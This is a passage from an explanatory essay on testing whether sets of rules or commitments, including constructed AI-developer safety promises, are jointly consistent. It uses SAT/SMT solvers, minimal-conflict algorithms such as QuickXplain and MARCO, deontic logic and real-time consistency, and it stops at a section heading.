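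### The majority operation

For rules about at most two variables, an exact test determines when three-variable checks give this guarantee. It uses a majority operation, which takes three values and returns any value that occurs at least twice, or may return anything if all three differ. The operation preserves a rule if applying it to any three solutions that keep the rule, one variable at a time, always gives another solution that keeps it.

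For example, take three solutions that each satisfy "a or b". If a is "yes" in at least two of them, the majority for a is "yes". Otherwise a is "no" in at least two, so b must be "yes" in those, and the majority for b is "yes". Chen (2006), in *A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra*, gives a similar proof for every rule of this form, including those with "not".

Barto and colleagues restate a theorem by Feder and Vardi about problems with a finite list of values and a finite list of permitted two-variable rules. Checking three variables at a time, and recording the consequences for each pair, guarantees that every partial solution extends to a full one if and only if some majority operation preserves all the rules.

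A rule that requires at least one of three things fails the majority test. The solutions yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-yes all satisfy it, but taking the majority in each position gives no-no-no, which violates it. "If x and y, then z" also fails the test. Simple propagation can still determine whether if-then rules like this conflict, even when combined with rules that forbid x, y and z from all being true, but it can't guarantee that every partial solution extends to a full one.

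### Tables that share columns

Sometimes we can tell that checking pairs is enough just by knowing which decisions each commitment covers. The relevant theorem comes from database theory. Each commitment can be written as a table of the combinations of choices it allows, with one column per decision. Two tables agree if every row of each matches some row of the other on the columns they share. A set of tables fits together if there is one large table, covering all the columns, from which we can recover each smaller table exactly by deleting the other columns.

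Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983) that tables that agree in pairs are certain to fit together only if their columns overlap without forming a cycle, and that they always do fit together in that case. Atserias and Kolaitis (2025), in *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions*, give the simplest counterexample with a cycle:

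| Table | Columns | Allowed rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| 2 | B, C | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| 3 | C, A | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

Every column contains both a 0 and a 1, so each pair of tables agrees. Combining tables 1 and 2 gives two possibilities for (A, B, C), namely (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Table 3 requires A and C to be equal, so it excludes both.

When there is no cycle, we can arrange the tables in a tree so that the tables containing any given column are connected. We start with a row from any table, choose a matching row from a neighbouring table, and continue outwards through the tree. Any column that a new table shares with the earlier tables also appears in the neighbour we reached it from, so a row that matches the neighbour's row matches every row chosen so far.

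The computer scientist Jeffrey Ullman describes a way to detect a cycle by hand. We cross out any column that appears in only one table and any table whose remaining columns all appear in another, and repeat until we can't cross out anything more. There is no cycle if this leaves a single table with no columns. With tables on ABC, BCD, BDE and DEF, we can cross out A and F, then the first and last tables, then C, and so on until no columns are left. With AB, BC and CA, we can't cross out anything, so there is a cycle.

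Adding a table on ABC to tables on AB, BC and CA removes the cycle. If the ABC table agrees with each of the others, it is already the large table that combines them. One policy that covers all three decisions can therefore make pairwise agreement enough to show joint consistency.

Agreement between tables is a stricter condition than passing a pairwise check, and confusing the two can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose three constructed rules require B to be "no", C to be "yes", and B and C to be the same. The columns form no cycle and any two of the rules are compatible, but all three together conflict. Their tables don't agree, because the table for the third rule has a row in which B and C are both "yes", while the table for B has no "yes" row. We have to delete unmatched rows like this one before relying on the theorem. Here, that leaves only the row in which both are "no", which the rule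 about C excludes, so the table ends up empty and shows that the rules conflict.

Ullman notes that when there is no cycle, a fixed sequence of such deletions always removes every row that can't be part of a full solution. If there is a cycle, the number of deletions can depend on the size of the tables, and the process may stop while a conflict remains.

### A practical test

A reader with a list of commitments can use these results as follows.

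1. Write down which quantities or decisions each commitment restricts, and do the same for any background fact that links them.
2. If every commitment only sets minimums and maximums for individual quantities, and no fact links the quantities, compare the highest minimum with the lowest maximum for each quantity.
3. If a fact does link them, keep only the commitments that set those limits and test them together against the fact.
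4. If the commitments and facts restrict yes-or-no decisions at most two at a time, or only set minimum and maximum gaps between dates, follow the consequences until a contradiction appears or nothing new follows. In the latter case, the commitments are jointly satisfiable.
5. Otherwise, treat each commitment and linking fact as a table and try crossing out columns and tables. If there is no cycle, list the allowed rows and delete unmatched ones until none are left to delete. The commitments conflict if a table becomes empty, and otherwise they are jointly satisfiable.
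6. If none of this applies, a clean pairwise check is inconclusive, and the whole set needs a joint test.

The three promises about testing models and publishing results fall under step 4. Let t mean that the developer tests the model and p that it publishes the result. The promise to publish every result is "not t or p", and the promise to test is "t". Since the result is hazardous, the promise to publish nothing hazardous is "not p". The first two promises together imply p, which contradicts the third.

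## How does a solver test a whole set and find the conflict?

In a fixed situation, testing a whole set takes one question to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. Since a course of action that keeps every commitment also keeps every smaller group, one question about a document with 405 rules replaces separate checks of 81,810 pairs and 10,989,810 triples. It may be a harder question, though, and a bare "no" doesn't show which rules clash. (Covering every situation in which the rules might apply takes more work.)

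### What a solver accepts and returns

A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver takes a list of clauses about yes-or-no decisions. Clauses are the "at least one of these" rules that appeared earlier. People have to rewrite other rules in this form, so "if we test, we publish" becomes "don't test, or publish". The solver returns either a set of choices, one for each decision, that satisfies every clause, or the answer "unsatisfiable". Anyone can check the choices against the clauses. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, some solvers also write out a proof that a separate program can check.

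An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also accepts statements about numbers. Given a + b > 3, a < 0 and b > 0, it might return a = −1 and b = 5. *Z3*, De Moura and Bjørner's tutorial on a solver from Microsoft Research, gives a scheduling example. Three jobs must each go through machine 1 and then machine 2, and all must finish within eight hours. A SAT solver makes the either-or choices about the order of the jobs on each machine, and an arithmetic solver checks whether the starting times fit.

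Suppose the SAT solver puts the jobs through machine 1 in the order 1, 2, 3. The jobs take two, three and two hours there, and job 3 then needs three hours on machine 2, so it can't finish before hour ten. The arithmetic solver rejects this order, and the SAT solver has to try another. The order 3, 2, 1 works, and the last job finishes at exactly hour eight.

### A loop of deadlines

In a constructed example, a developer makes five commitments about the risk report for a new model:

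- C1: publish the report within 30 days of release.
- C2: publish it only after external review ends.
- C3: give the reviewers at least 45 days.
- C4: start the review within 10 days of release.
- C5: send the regulator a copy within 7 days of publication.

The background fact is that the review cannot start before release. Here are three plans, all of which start the review on the day of release and send the regulator a copy on the day of publication:

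| Plan | Review ends | Publication | Commitment broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the reviewers | day 45 | day 45 | C1 |
| Publish during the review | day 45 | day 30 | C2 |
| Cut the review short | day 30 | day 30 | C3 |

Every pair of commitments leaves out at least one of C1, C2 and C3, so at least one of these plans keeps both commitments in the pair. The whole set therefore passes a pairwise check.

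To test all five together, let r be the date of release, s the start of the review, e its end, p the date of publication and g the date on which the regulator gets a copy. Each condition limits the gap between two dates:

| Condition | Inequality |
|---|---|
| C1 | p − r ≤ 30 |
| C2 | e − p ≤ 0 |
| C3 | s − e ≤ −45 |
| C4 | s − r ≤ 10 |
| C5 | g − p ≤ 7 |
| Background fact | r − s ≤ 0 |

The next step is to add the inequalities for C1, C2, C3 and the background fact. On the left, each date appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the dates cancel. The right sides add up to 30 + 0 − 45 + 0 = −15. The sum is 0 ≤ −15, which is false, so no dates satisfy all four conditions.

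Solvers find such contradictions by building a graph in which each date is a point and each inequality y − x ≤ c is an arrow from x to y with length c. In the example, the arrows form a loop from r to p to e to s and back to r, and their lengths add up to −15. UPC's *General overview of a T-Solver for Difference Logic* proves that a set of such inequalities is inconsistent exactly when the graph contains a loop whose total length is negative.

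Conversely, if there is no negative loop, we can find dates that meet every condition. We add a starting point with an arrow of length 0 to every date, and set each date equal to the length of the shortest route to it from that point. If an arrow of length c runs from x to y, the shortest route to y can't be longer than the route through x, so y ≤ x + c, as the condition requires. With a negative loop, some dates would have no shortest route, because going round the loop again would always make the route shorter.

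For example, if the developer changes the 30 days in C1 to 45, the loop's total rises to 0. The shortest routes then give r = s = −45 and e = p = g = 0. The review starts on the day of release and ends 45 days later, and the developer publishes the report and sends the regulator a copy the day the review ends.

The total of −15 also shows that the original commitments have to be loosened by 15 days in total. The developer could allow itself 15 more days to publish, give the reviewers 15 fewer days, or arrange for the review to start 15 days before release. It could also split the 15 days among these changes.

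### Finding a minimal conflict

Suppose a negative loop passes through each date at most once, and each of its arrows comes from a different condition. If removing any one commitment leaves no other negative loop among the rest, the loop is already a minimal conflict, given the background. Here the conflict consists of C1, C2 and C3. This shortcut applies only to gaps between dates. For other kinds of commitments, a solver may return just "unsatisfiable", or a conflicting group that includes some unnecessary commitments. The solver's yes-or-no answers are enough to reduce any such group to a minimal conflict.

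Marques-Silva and Mencía (2020), in *Reasoning About Inconsistent Formulas*, describe the simplest method, which removes one commitment at a time and tests the rest. If the rest still conflict, the removed commitment stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. In the example, this gives:

| Removed | Remaining commitments | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | C2, C3, C4, C5 | compatible | put C1 back |
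| C2 | C1, C3, C4, C5 | compatible | put C2 back |
| C3 | C1, C2, C4, C5 | compatible | put C3 back |
| C4 | C1, C2, C3, C5 | conflict | leave C4 out |
| C5 | C1, C2, C3 | conflict | leave C5 out |

The result is C1, C2 and C3. This set is minimal because each commitment in it was put back when the others were compatible without it. After that, the set could only shrink, and removing commitments can't create a conflict.

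If a set contains several minimal conflicts, the order of removal determines which one this method finds. The method discards a commitment it tests early if the remaining ones still conflict without it. Someone who is more willing to change certain commitments can therefore test those last. If they conflict among themselves, the method will return a conflict that contains only them.

Deletion takes one test per commitment, which adds up when each test is slow. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can discard a whole block of commitments with one test. Rodler reports that even professors who specialise in algorithms usually have to work through an example before they understand it. On the five commitments it runs as follows:

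1. Test all five commitments, which conflict, and then the background fact alone, which is consistent.
2. Split the list into C1, C2, C3 and C4, C5. The commitments C1, C2 and C3 conflict without the other two, so discard C4 and C5.
3. Split what is left into C1, C2 and C3. Since C1 and C2 are compatible, the conflict must include C3.
4. Treat C3 as background and look for the rest of the conflict in C1 and C2. Since C3 is consistent by itself, the conflict must include at least one of them.
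5. Test C3 with C1. They are compatible, so the conflict must include C2.
6. Test C3 with C2. They are compatible too, so the conflict must include C1.

We must treat C3 as background. If we tested C1 and C2 as one half and C3 as the other, both halves would pass, because the conflict involves commitments from both.

QuickXplain took seven tests here, while deletion takes six, counting the initial test of the whole set. QuickXplain's advantage appears with longer lists. Suppose a set of 405 rules contains a single minimal conflict of three. Deletion takes 406 tests. QuickXplain reaches single rules in at most nine rounds of halving, and in each round at most three blocks contain a member of the conflict. Splitting a block takes at most two tests, so the total is at most 56, including the two at the start.

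QuickXplain loses this advantage when the conflict includes most of the set, as in the ring of twenty data centres, because it can discard little. Marques-Silva and Mencía note that in the worst case, every known method needs a number of tests at least proportional to the size of the set. QuickXplain needs only yes-or-no answers, so it also works with judges other than solvers. For example, He et al. use it with a language model.

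### Listing every conflict

Suppose the developer adds a sixth commitment, C6, that the report will cover at least the first 40 days of public use. This means p − r ≥ 40, which contradicts C1. A pairwise check would find this conflict, and the developer might respond by dropping C6. Every pair would then pass again, but C1, C2 and C3 would still conflict. To avoid a repair that leaves the set inconsistent, the developer needs to know all the minimal conflicts.

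Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, present an algorithm called MARCO that lists them. It keeps a record of which groups of commitments it has already settled, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group that the record doesn't yet cover.
2. Test it with a solver.
3. If it conflicts, shrink it to a minimal conflict, for example by deletion. If it is compatible, add commitments for as long as the group stays compatible.
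4. If the result is a conflict, mark every group that contains it as conflicting. If the result is compatible, mark every group inside it as compatible.

The record is itself a set of clauses, in which each commitment has a yes-or-no variable for whether a group includes it. After finding that C1 and C6 conflict, for instance, MARCO adds the clause "leave out C1 or leave out C6". A SAT solver can then find a new group to test, or prove that none remains.

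Leaving out the harmless C4 and C5, there are 16 groups, counting the empty one. One possible run settles all of them in five rounds:

| Group picked | Result | After shrinking or growing | Groups newly settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, C3, C6 | conflict | C1, C6 | 4 |
| C1, C2, C3 | conflict | C1, C2, C3 | 1 |
| C2, C3, C6 | compatible | C2, C3, C6 | 8 |
| C1, C2 | compatible | C1, C2 | 2 |
| C1, C3 | compatible | C1, C3 | 1 |

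MARCO has found both minimal conflicts, which share C1. It has also found the three compatible groups to which no other commitment can be added without causing a conflict. Mark Liffiton offers a free program, also called *MARCO*, that runs the algorithm on SAT and SMT problems.

### Repairs hit every conflict

The commitments missing from each of those three compatible groups form a repair. The developer can drop C1 alone, C2 and C6, or C3 and C6. Each repair includes at least one member of every minimal conflict, and if the developer kept any commitment in the repair, at least one conflict would remain. These repairs are called the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

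Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved this relationship while studying faulty equipment. He defined a conflict as a group of components that cannot all be working properly, given the observations, and a diagnosis as a minimal group of components whose failure would explain those observations. In his example, a circuit with five logic gates gives the wrong outputs. One diagnosis is a single gate and the other two are pairs that share a gate, which is the same pattern as the three repairs above.

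If a repair misses a conflict entirely, all of that conflict's members stay in the set, so the set remains inconsistent. If the repair removes at least one member of every minimal conflict, the remaining set contains no minimal conflict and must be consistent, because deletion would find a minimal conflict in any inconsistent set. Someone who knows all the minimal repairs can also work out the minimal conflicts.

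Reiter's theorem was correct, but his algorithm for finding all the diagnoses contained an error. Russell Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that it could miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version. Rodler cites this error as a reason to publish full proofs of such algorithms. He was the first to publish one for QuickXplain.

Dropping the fewest commitments isn't always the best repair. If C1 were a legal deadline, the developer could treat it as background, and would then have to change C6 and either C2 or C3. The developer could also give each commitment a weight and use a MaxSAT solver to find the repair that gives up the least total weight. The theorem can also help the developer choose changes smaller than dropping a commitment. Extending the deadline in C1 to 40 days resolves its conflict with C6 but not the other conflict, while extending it to 45 days resolves both.

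### The cost of an answer

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability (SAT) is NP-complete, as *Computing with SAT Oracles* (Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and Morgado, 2019) recounts. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast method for every SAT problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. But some kinds of commitment are much easier to check. For commitments about gaps between dates, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of dates times the number of conditions.

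To confirm that ten clauses form a minimal conflict, we have to show that the ten cannot all be satisfied together and that each of the ten groups of nine can be. One solution for each group of nine is enough to prove that it is satisfiable, but proving that the full set conflicts may take a very long argument. Christos Papadimitriou and David Wolfe proved in 1988 that recognising a minimal conflict is complete for the class DP, whose problems require a yes to one NP question and a no to another.

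A minimal conflict need not be the smallest one. Both conflicts in the example are minimal, but the one between C1 and C6 has fewer members. Marques-Silva and Mencía report that deciding whether a set of clauses has a conflict of at most a given size is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems with NP at its first level. Someone looking for a small conflict has to find a small enough group of commitments and then show that no course of action satisfies all of them.

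A set of commitments can have too many minimal conflicts for even an ideal solver to list quickly. In another constructed example, a developer makes thirty promises that each require 7% of its computing power. Any 14 promises take 98%, and any 15 take 105%, so every group of 15 is a minimal conflict. There are 155,117,520 such groups, and no set of thirty commitments can have more minimal conflicts. The developer would learn more from being told that it can keep at most 14 of the promises than from reading the list.

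In practice, solvers do far better than the worst case suggests. SAT solvers routinely handle problems from hardware and software testing with millions of clauses. MARCO returns each conflict as it finds it, so it can be useful even when a complete list is infeasible. Liffiton and colleagues found that it can return its first conflict about as quickly as the best methods for finding a single one, and each later conflict after a similar wait.

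But small problems can still be too hard for a solver. In the earlier example, the safety tests must all take place in different weeks, and there is one week too few. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that when this problem is written as clauses in the usual way, every resolution proof of the conflict is exponentially long in the number of tests. Counting the weeks makes the conflict obvious, and a solver that can reason about sums can find it that way. So how someone writes down a set of commitments can matter more than its length.

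### Impossibility theorems found by computer

Economists have long studied principles that look reasonable separately but conflict when combined, so their field is a good test of these methods. One problem is how someone who can rank individual outcomes should rank sets of outcomes when they can't control which outcome in the set they will get. Voters face this problem when they compare ties between different groups of candidates.

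Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that two plausible principles for ranking sets of objects conflict when there are at least six objects. Dominance requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Independence requires that if set A is better than set B, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse their order.

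*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) searches for such conflicts with a SAT solver. A solver can test only a fixed number of objects at a time, but an impossibility theorem has to cover every larger number too. The paper therefore proves that for principles with a certain logical form, a conflict that arises with n objects also arises with any larger number. All 20 principles in the search have this form.

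Six objects make 63 nonempty sets, which can be ranked in about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways, allowing ties. That is too many to check one by one. Geist and Endriss instead used at most 4,005 yes-or-no variables, most of which record whether one set ranks at least as high as another. A solver then confirmed Kannai and Peleg's theorem for six objects in about five seconds.

They then tested every combination of the 20 principles with up to eight objects, about 8.4 million problems in all. At one second each, these would have taken roughly 100 days. But adding principles or objects to a conflicting combination can't resolve the conflict, and any smaller part of a consistent combination is also consistent. The program used these facts to skip problems, and switched every 15 minutes between working up from small combinations and working down from large ones. The whole search took about a day on one processor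 core.

The search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations out of about a million, all of which come from 84 minimal impossibility theorems. Some of these theorems were already known and others followed easily from known results, but several were new and surprising. For the theorems that arise with up to seven objects, the solver also produced proofs that a separate program could check. The search could not rule out further conflicts that appear only with more than eight objects.

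The economists Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu claimed in 2000 that four principles were consistent because a particular ranking satisfied them all. Ritxar Arlegi showed in 2003 that this ranking violates one of them, independence, but that left open whether some other ranking might work. The computer search showed that none does when there are at least four objects.

Geist and Endriss then wrote out a short proof by hand. Number four objects from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Besides independence, the proof uses three principles:

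- Simple uncertainty aversion makes {2} better than {1, 3}, because a certain middling outcome beats a gamble between a better and a worse one. Adding object 4 to both, independence makes {2, 4} at least as good as {1, 3, 4}.
- Simple dominance makes {3, 4} better than {4}. Adding object 1 to both, independence makes {1, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}.
- Simple top monotonicity makes {1, 4} better than {2, 4}, because its best object is better and its worst is the same.

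Together, these steps make {2, 4} better than itself, a contradictory loop like the one with the 30-day and 45-day deadlines. For each of the four principles, the computer also produced a ranking that satisfies the other three, so the conflict needs all four. The count of four leaves out two background assumptions, the ordering of the individual objects and the transitivity of rankings (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Both were among the 20 principles in the search, so the same conflict has six members there.

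## What changes when duties are conditional, timed or ranked?

Many safety commitments apply only under some condition, called a trigger. A plain test of joint satisfiability is misleading for such commitments, because a developer keeps an if-then rule whenever its trigger doesn't occur.

In a constructed example, a developer promises

- if a model crosses a danger threshold, to withdraw it from every customer the same day, and
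- if a hospital relies on a model, to keep it running there for 90 days after giving notice.

| Situation | Duties that apply | Action that keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trigger | none | withdraw or keep running |
| Threshold only | withdraw | withdraw |
| Hospital only | keep running | keep running |
| Both triggers | withdraw, keep running | none |

A solver that searches for any situation and action satisfying both rules can return the first row, where neither rule requires anything. Any set of if-then rules passes this test if all its triggers can be absent at once.

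A better test checks whether each rule has at least one situation in which its trigger occurs and the developer can do what it requires without breaking another rule. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), who study timing requirements for machines, mention an earlier test of this kind. The two promises pass this test too, because of the second and third rows. The conflict is in the fourth row, and only a test of every row finds it.

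The plain test and the full test differ in one quantifier:

- Plain test: there is a feasible situation s and an action x such that x keeps every duty that applies in s (∃s ∃x).
- Full test: for every feasible situation s there is an action x that keeps every duty that applies in s (∀s ∃x).

The order of the quantifiers also matters. Requiring one action that works in every situation (∃x ∀s) is too strict because the developer can withdraw the model in one situation and keep it running in another.

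The full test takes more computation, since twenty triggers that can occur in any combination produce 1,048,576 situations. For yes-or-no decisions, the general problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like the search for a small conflict in the previous section. If situations differ only in which duties apply, and the same actions are open in all of them, an extra trigger can never make the duties easier to satisfy together. It is then enough to test the combinations to which no other trigger could be added. If all twenty triggers can occur together, only that combination needs testing.

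### Must a consistent code rule out every dilemma?

The developer in the example could avoid the case in the fourth row by never selling hospitals a model that might cross the threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether a code is inconsistent if it leads to a dilemma only in some circumstances.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that rules can conflict in some circumstances and still be consistent. By her definition, rules are consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. This adds a quantifier in front of the full test (∃ world ∀s ∃x). The two promises pass because in some possible world no hospital ever relies on a dangerous model. The rules for the mine pump also pass, because a mine could have no methane.

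*Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2017) explains Marcus's reasoning. In logic, sentences are consistent if they are all true in some possible world, and Marcus treated rules similarly. She asked whether people *could* obey the rules, not whether they do, to separate personal failings from cases in which circumstances make obedience impossible. Under this definition, a person can face a real dilemma even if the code is consistent. Payette acknowledges that many moral philosophers might prefer a definition about this world and the people in it. A developer's customers have the same reason to prefer one, since they need to know whether the developer can keep its promises in situations that might actually arise.

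Georg Henrik von Wright reasoned that a rational lawmaker intends people to be able to follow the rules, so he called a set of rules consistent if people can follow it. For obligations, this means that their contents are jointly consistent. Unlike MuNoCC, the conflict checker from the red shirt example, he tested permissions one at a time, each together with all the obligations, because nobody has to use every permission at once.

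C. L. Hamblin's *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules* treats rules as dividing possible sequences of events into legal and illegal ones. We can picture the future as a tree whose branches are steps the agent might take. A quandary is a point at which every available step is illegal. Payette describes two of Hamblin's standards for a code. The stricter one requires that no path lead to a quandary, while the weaker one requires only that the agent can avoid quandaries by choosing the right path.

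The promises about testing models and publishing results show the difference. Suppose the developer has made only the two publication promises, and any test result would be hazardous. Testing the model then leads to a quandary, but skipping the test avoids it, so the code meets the weaker standard but not the stricter one. If the developer also promises to test, the code fails both. Running the test is still a legal first step, so someone who looked only one step ahead would miss the problem.

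### Logics of obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, in which OA means "A is obligatory". In the standard version, OA is true when A holds in every ideal world, and under an axiom called D, OA and O¬A cannot both be true. A conflict of duties is therefore a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a single conflict would make every action obligatory.

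Goble's *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013) begins with a woman named Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon of an important committee meeting. She ought to do each but can't do both. Two widely accepted principles imply that her situation is impossible:

- Agglomeration: if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both, or (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B).
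- "Ought implies can": if you ought to do something, it is possible for you to do it.

Agglomeration implies that Ada ought to attend both events. The second principle then implies that she can, but she can't. The two principles and the claim that such conflicts occur therefore form a minimal conflict, because all three can't be true together, though any two can. Bernard Williams, who named agglomeration in 1965, proposed giving it up. Ada would then have a duty to attend each event but no duty to attend both.

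Agglomeration also lets standard deontic logic detect conflicts among more than two duties, even though axiom D mentions only two. Let A, B and C stand for giving 40% of computing power to safety research, customers and academics respectively. From OA and OB, agglomeration gives O(A ∧ B). Doing both A and B leaves too little computing power for C, so O¬C follows, which contradicts OC under axiom D.

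Goble's conflict-tolerant logic P avoids the contradiction by doing without agglomeration. Bas van Fraassen proposed another approach in 1973, which John Horty later restated in terms of default reasoning. It uses every group of compatible duties to which no other duty can be added without creating a conflict. For the three promises, these groups are the three pairs. An action is obligatory if at least one group requires it. Horty also considered a more cautious version, in which every group must require it.

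| Logic | Result for the three 40% promises |
|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | a contradiction, so everything is obligatory |
| Goble's P | three separate duties, but no duty to keep any two together |
| Van Fraassen | for each pair, a duty to keep both, but no duty to keep all three |
| Horty's cautious version | a duty to keep at least two of the three |

Goble's P is weaker than necessary here, since the developer could keep any two of the promises. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte extend P to a logic that combines duties as far as possible. When all the duties are compatible, this logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic.

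A logic that tolerates conflicts may also fail to report them. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, criticize nearly all the logics in Goble's survey for this. Their example is a duty to leave a building because of a fire inside and a duty to stay because of a sandstorm outside. The two duties can coexist without contradiction, but someone will have to break one, and lawmakers would want to know. Robaldo and Pozzato therefore represent conflicts explicitly, including those that depend on background facts. For example, a duty to pay at a parking meter conflicts with a ban on cash if the meter takes only cash. But they define a conflict as a pair of rules where complying with one means violating the other. No two of the 40% promises conflict in this sense, so the three together don't count as a conflict.

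Some duties apply only after someone has broken another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses an example that amounts to four statements:

1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise.
3. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise.
4. You don't keep it.

In standard deontic logic, the first two of these imply a duty not to apologise and the last two imply a duty to apologise, although they all seem consistent.

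AI developers could face the same problem with a promise to report any breach of their safety policy. Once a breach has happened, the developer can no longer keep every commitment, so the full test would fail for a trivial reason. A sensible remedy is to treat the breach as a background fact and ask whether the developer can still keep the remaining duties.

### Rules with deadlines

Deadlines can make a breach inevitable well before it happens. Jéron and colleagues use two rules for a machine as an example:

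- R1: respond to every request 3 to 4 time units after it arrives.
- R2: 5 time units after a repair signal, stay off for 3 time units, without responding to anything.

Suppose a machine receives a repair signal at time 0 and a request at time 3. The repair signal requires it to be off at times 5, 6 and 7, but the request requires a response at time 6 or 7. At time 3 the machine hasn't broken either rule, but it can no longer keep both.

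A set of rules is real-time consistent (rt-consistent) if every finite history that has broken no rule can continue forever without breaking one. R1 and R2 are each rt-consistent, but together they are not.

To find such a problem, we only need to look for a history that has broken no rule but will break one at the next step, whatever happens. Starting from any doomed history, we can keep adding steps that break no rule until every possible next step breaks one. We must eventually reach that point, because otherwise the history wouldn't have been doomed.

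Jéron and colleagues then add a third rule, R3, which forbids requests for 5 time units after a repair signal. The three rules together are rt-consistent. The history that led to trouble had broken no rule before R3 was added, but its request at time 3 now breaks R3 immediately.

Adding a rule can restore or break rt-consistency, whereas adding a commitment never makes an unsatisfiable set satisfiable. Methods for finding minimal conflicts, such as deletion and QuickXplain, therefore don't carry over directly to rt-consistency.

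Checking rt-consistency takes a lot of computation. Partial consistency takes less and is checked on pairs of rules. It focuses on moments when the next step could break either rule. Suppose one history reaches such a moment within k steps and then keeps the first rule forever, and another does the same for the second rule. The two rules are partially consistent if, for every such k, a single history also reaches such a moment within k steps and then keeps both rules forever. The check can account for other rules by requiring all these histories to keep them as well.

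If a pair fails this check, the pair and the other rules taken into account are not rt-consistent. But a set can fail to be rt-consistent even when every pair passes. In a constructed example, a developer promises to hold

- a security review the day after any report of attempted theft of model weights,
- a misuse review the day after any report of serious misuse, and
- a privacy review the day after any report of leaked data.

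The developer's staff can hold at most two reviews a day. If all three kinds of report arrive on Monday, the developer has not yet broken a promise but will break one on Tuesday. Any two of the promises are rt-consistent. Every pair is also partially consistent, even if the check takes the third promise into account, because the check requires only one history in which every promise is kept, such as one where the third kind of report never arrives.

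### Adding rules after a counterexample

Checking every rule at once can be too slow, so Jéron and colleagues begin with small groups. Their first method works as follows:

1. Take a pair of rules and search for a history that has broken neither but will inevitably break one.
2. If there is such a history, check it against all the other rules.
3. If it breaks none of them, stop. The whole set is not rt-consistent, and this history proves it.
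4. If it breaks one, add that rule to the group and search again.

For R1 and R2, the method finds a history like the one with the request at time 3. That history breaks R3, so the method adds R3 to the group. It then finds no further counterexample.

However, the method would miss the conflict among the three reviews. As Jéron and colleagues present it, the method starts from pairs and enlarges a group only after finding a counterexample. No pair of review promises has one, so the method never tests all three together. They say the method can prove a whole set rt-consistent if groups may grow to the size of the set, but that is true only if it tests the whole set.

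They also describe two faster methods, which search only up to a fixed number of steps. One uses partial consistency. The other looks for groups of rules, up to a chosen size, that conflict at the next step.

They tried all three on six sets of requirements for a factory system in which a carriage and a pushing arm move objects onto a conveyor belt. Each set had 15 to 29 requirements, and the reported settings used groups of two and a search depth of 40 steps.

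| Set | First method | Partial consistency | Next-step conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 requirements | 5 found, 24 seconds | 4 found, 36 seconds | 5 found, 39 seconds |
| 18 requirements (first set) | 1 found, 21 seconds | none found, 55 seconds | 1 found, 101 seconds |
| 29 requirements | none found, 5,311 seconds | none found, 138 seconds | none found, 232 seconds |

None of the methods found a problem in the other three sets. Partial consistency missed one of the problems that the other two found in the first set, and the only one they found in the second. Jéron and colleagues recommend running several methods in parallel, because none of them is complete. With groups of two, a clean result also leaves open the possibility of a conflict among three rules. (Audits of larger industrial rule sets give a better idea of how common such conflicts are.)

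### Keeping rules whatever others do

A set of rules is satisfiable if all of them hold in some course of events. It is realisable if the agent has a strategy for keeping them whatever the environment does. Realisability is like winning a game in which the environment and the agent take turns, so the quantifiers in its definition alternate at every step (∀∃∀∃…). Jéron and colleagues place rt-consistency between the two because the quantifiers in its definition alternate only once.

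R1, R2 and R3 are rt-consistent but not realisable if the requests and repair signals come from outside the machine. The machine can't stop a user from sending a request during maintenance, which would break R3. So R3 makes sense as an assumption about users but not as a promise about the machine. A developer that promises nobody will misuse its model has the same problem.

Rules can also be realisable without being rt-consistent. In a variation on the constructed example, the developer makes only the security and misuse promises, can hold one review a day, and has two days to complete each review. At most one report of each kind arrives in any month. If the developer starts work promptly, it will always meet both deadlines. But if both reports arrive on Monday and it does nothing on Tuesday, it hasn't yet broken a promise, but it can't complete both reviews on Wednesday, when they are due.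 A failure of rt-consistency may therefore mean only that the developer has to start work promptly.

Sometimes a developer would need to foresee the future to be sure of keeping all its promises. Suppose it promises to warn customers the day before any outage at its cloud supplier, and never to issue a false warning. For every possible record of outages, there is a set of warnings that keeps both promises. But the developer has to decide whether to warn before it knows whether there will be an outage, so no strategy guarantees both. It could keep either promise alone, the first by warning every day and the second by never warning. When we apply the full test, we should therefore describe each situation using only what the developer would know when it has to act.

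Bernhard Aichernig and colleagues published a test of this stricter kind in 2017. It uses an SMT solver to check whether a system can respond to inputs it doesn't control while meeting all its requirements, up to a fixed number of steps.

### Ranked commitments

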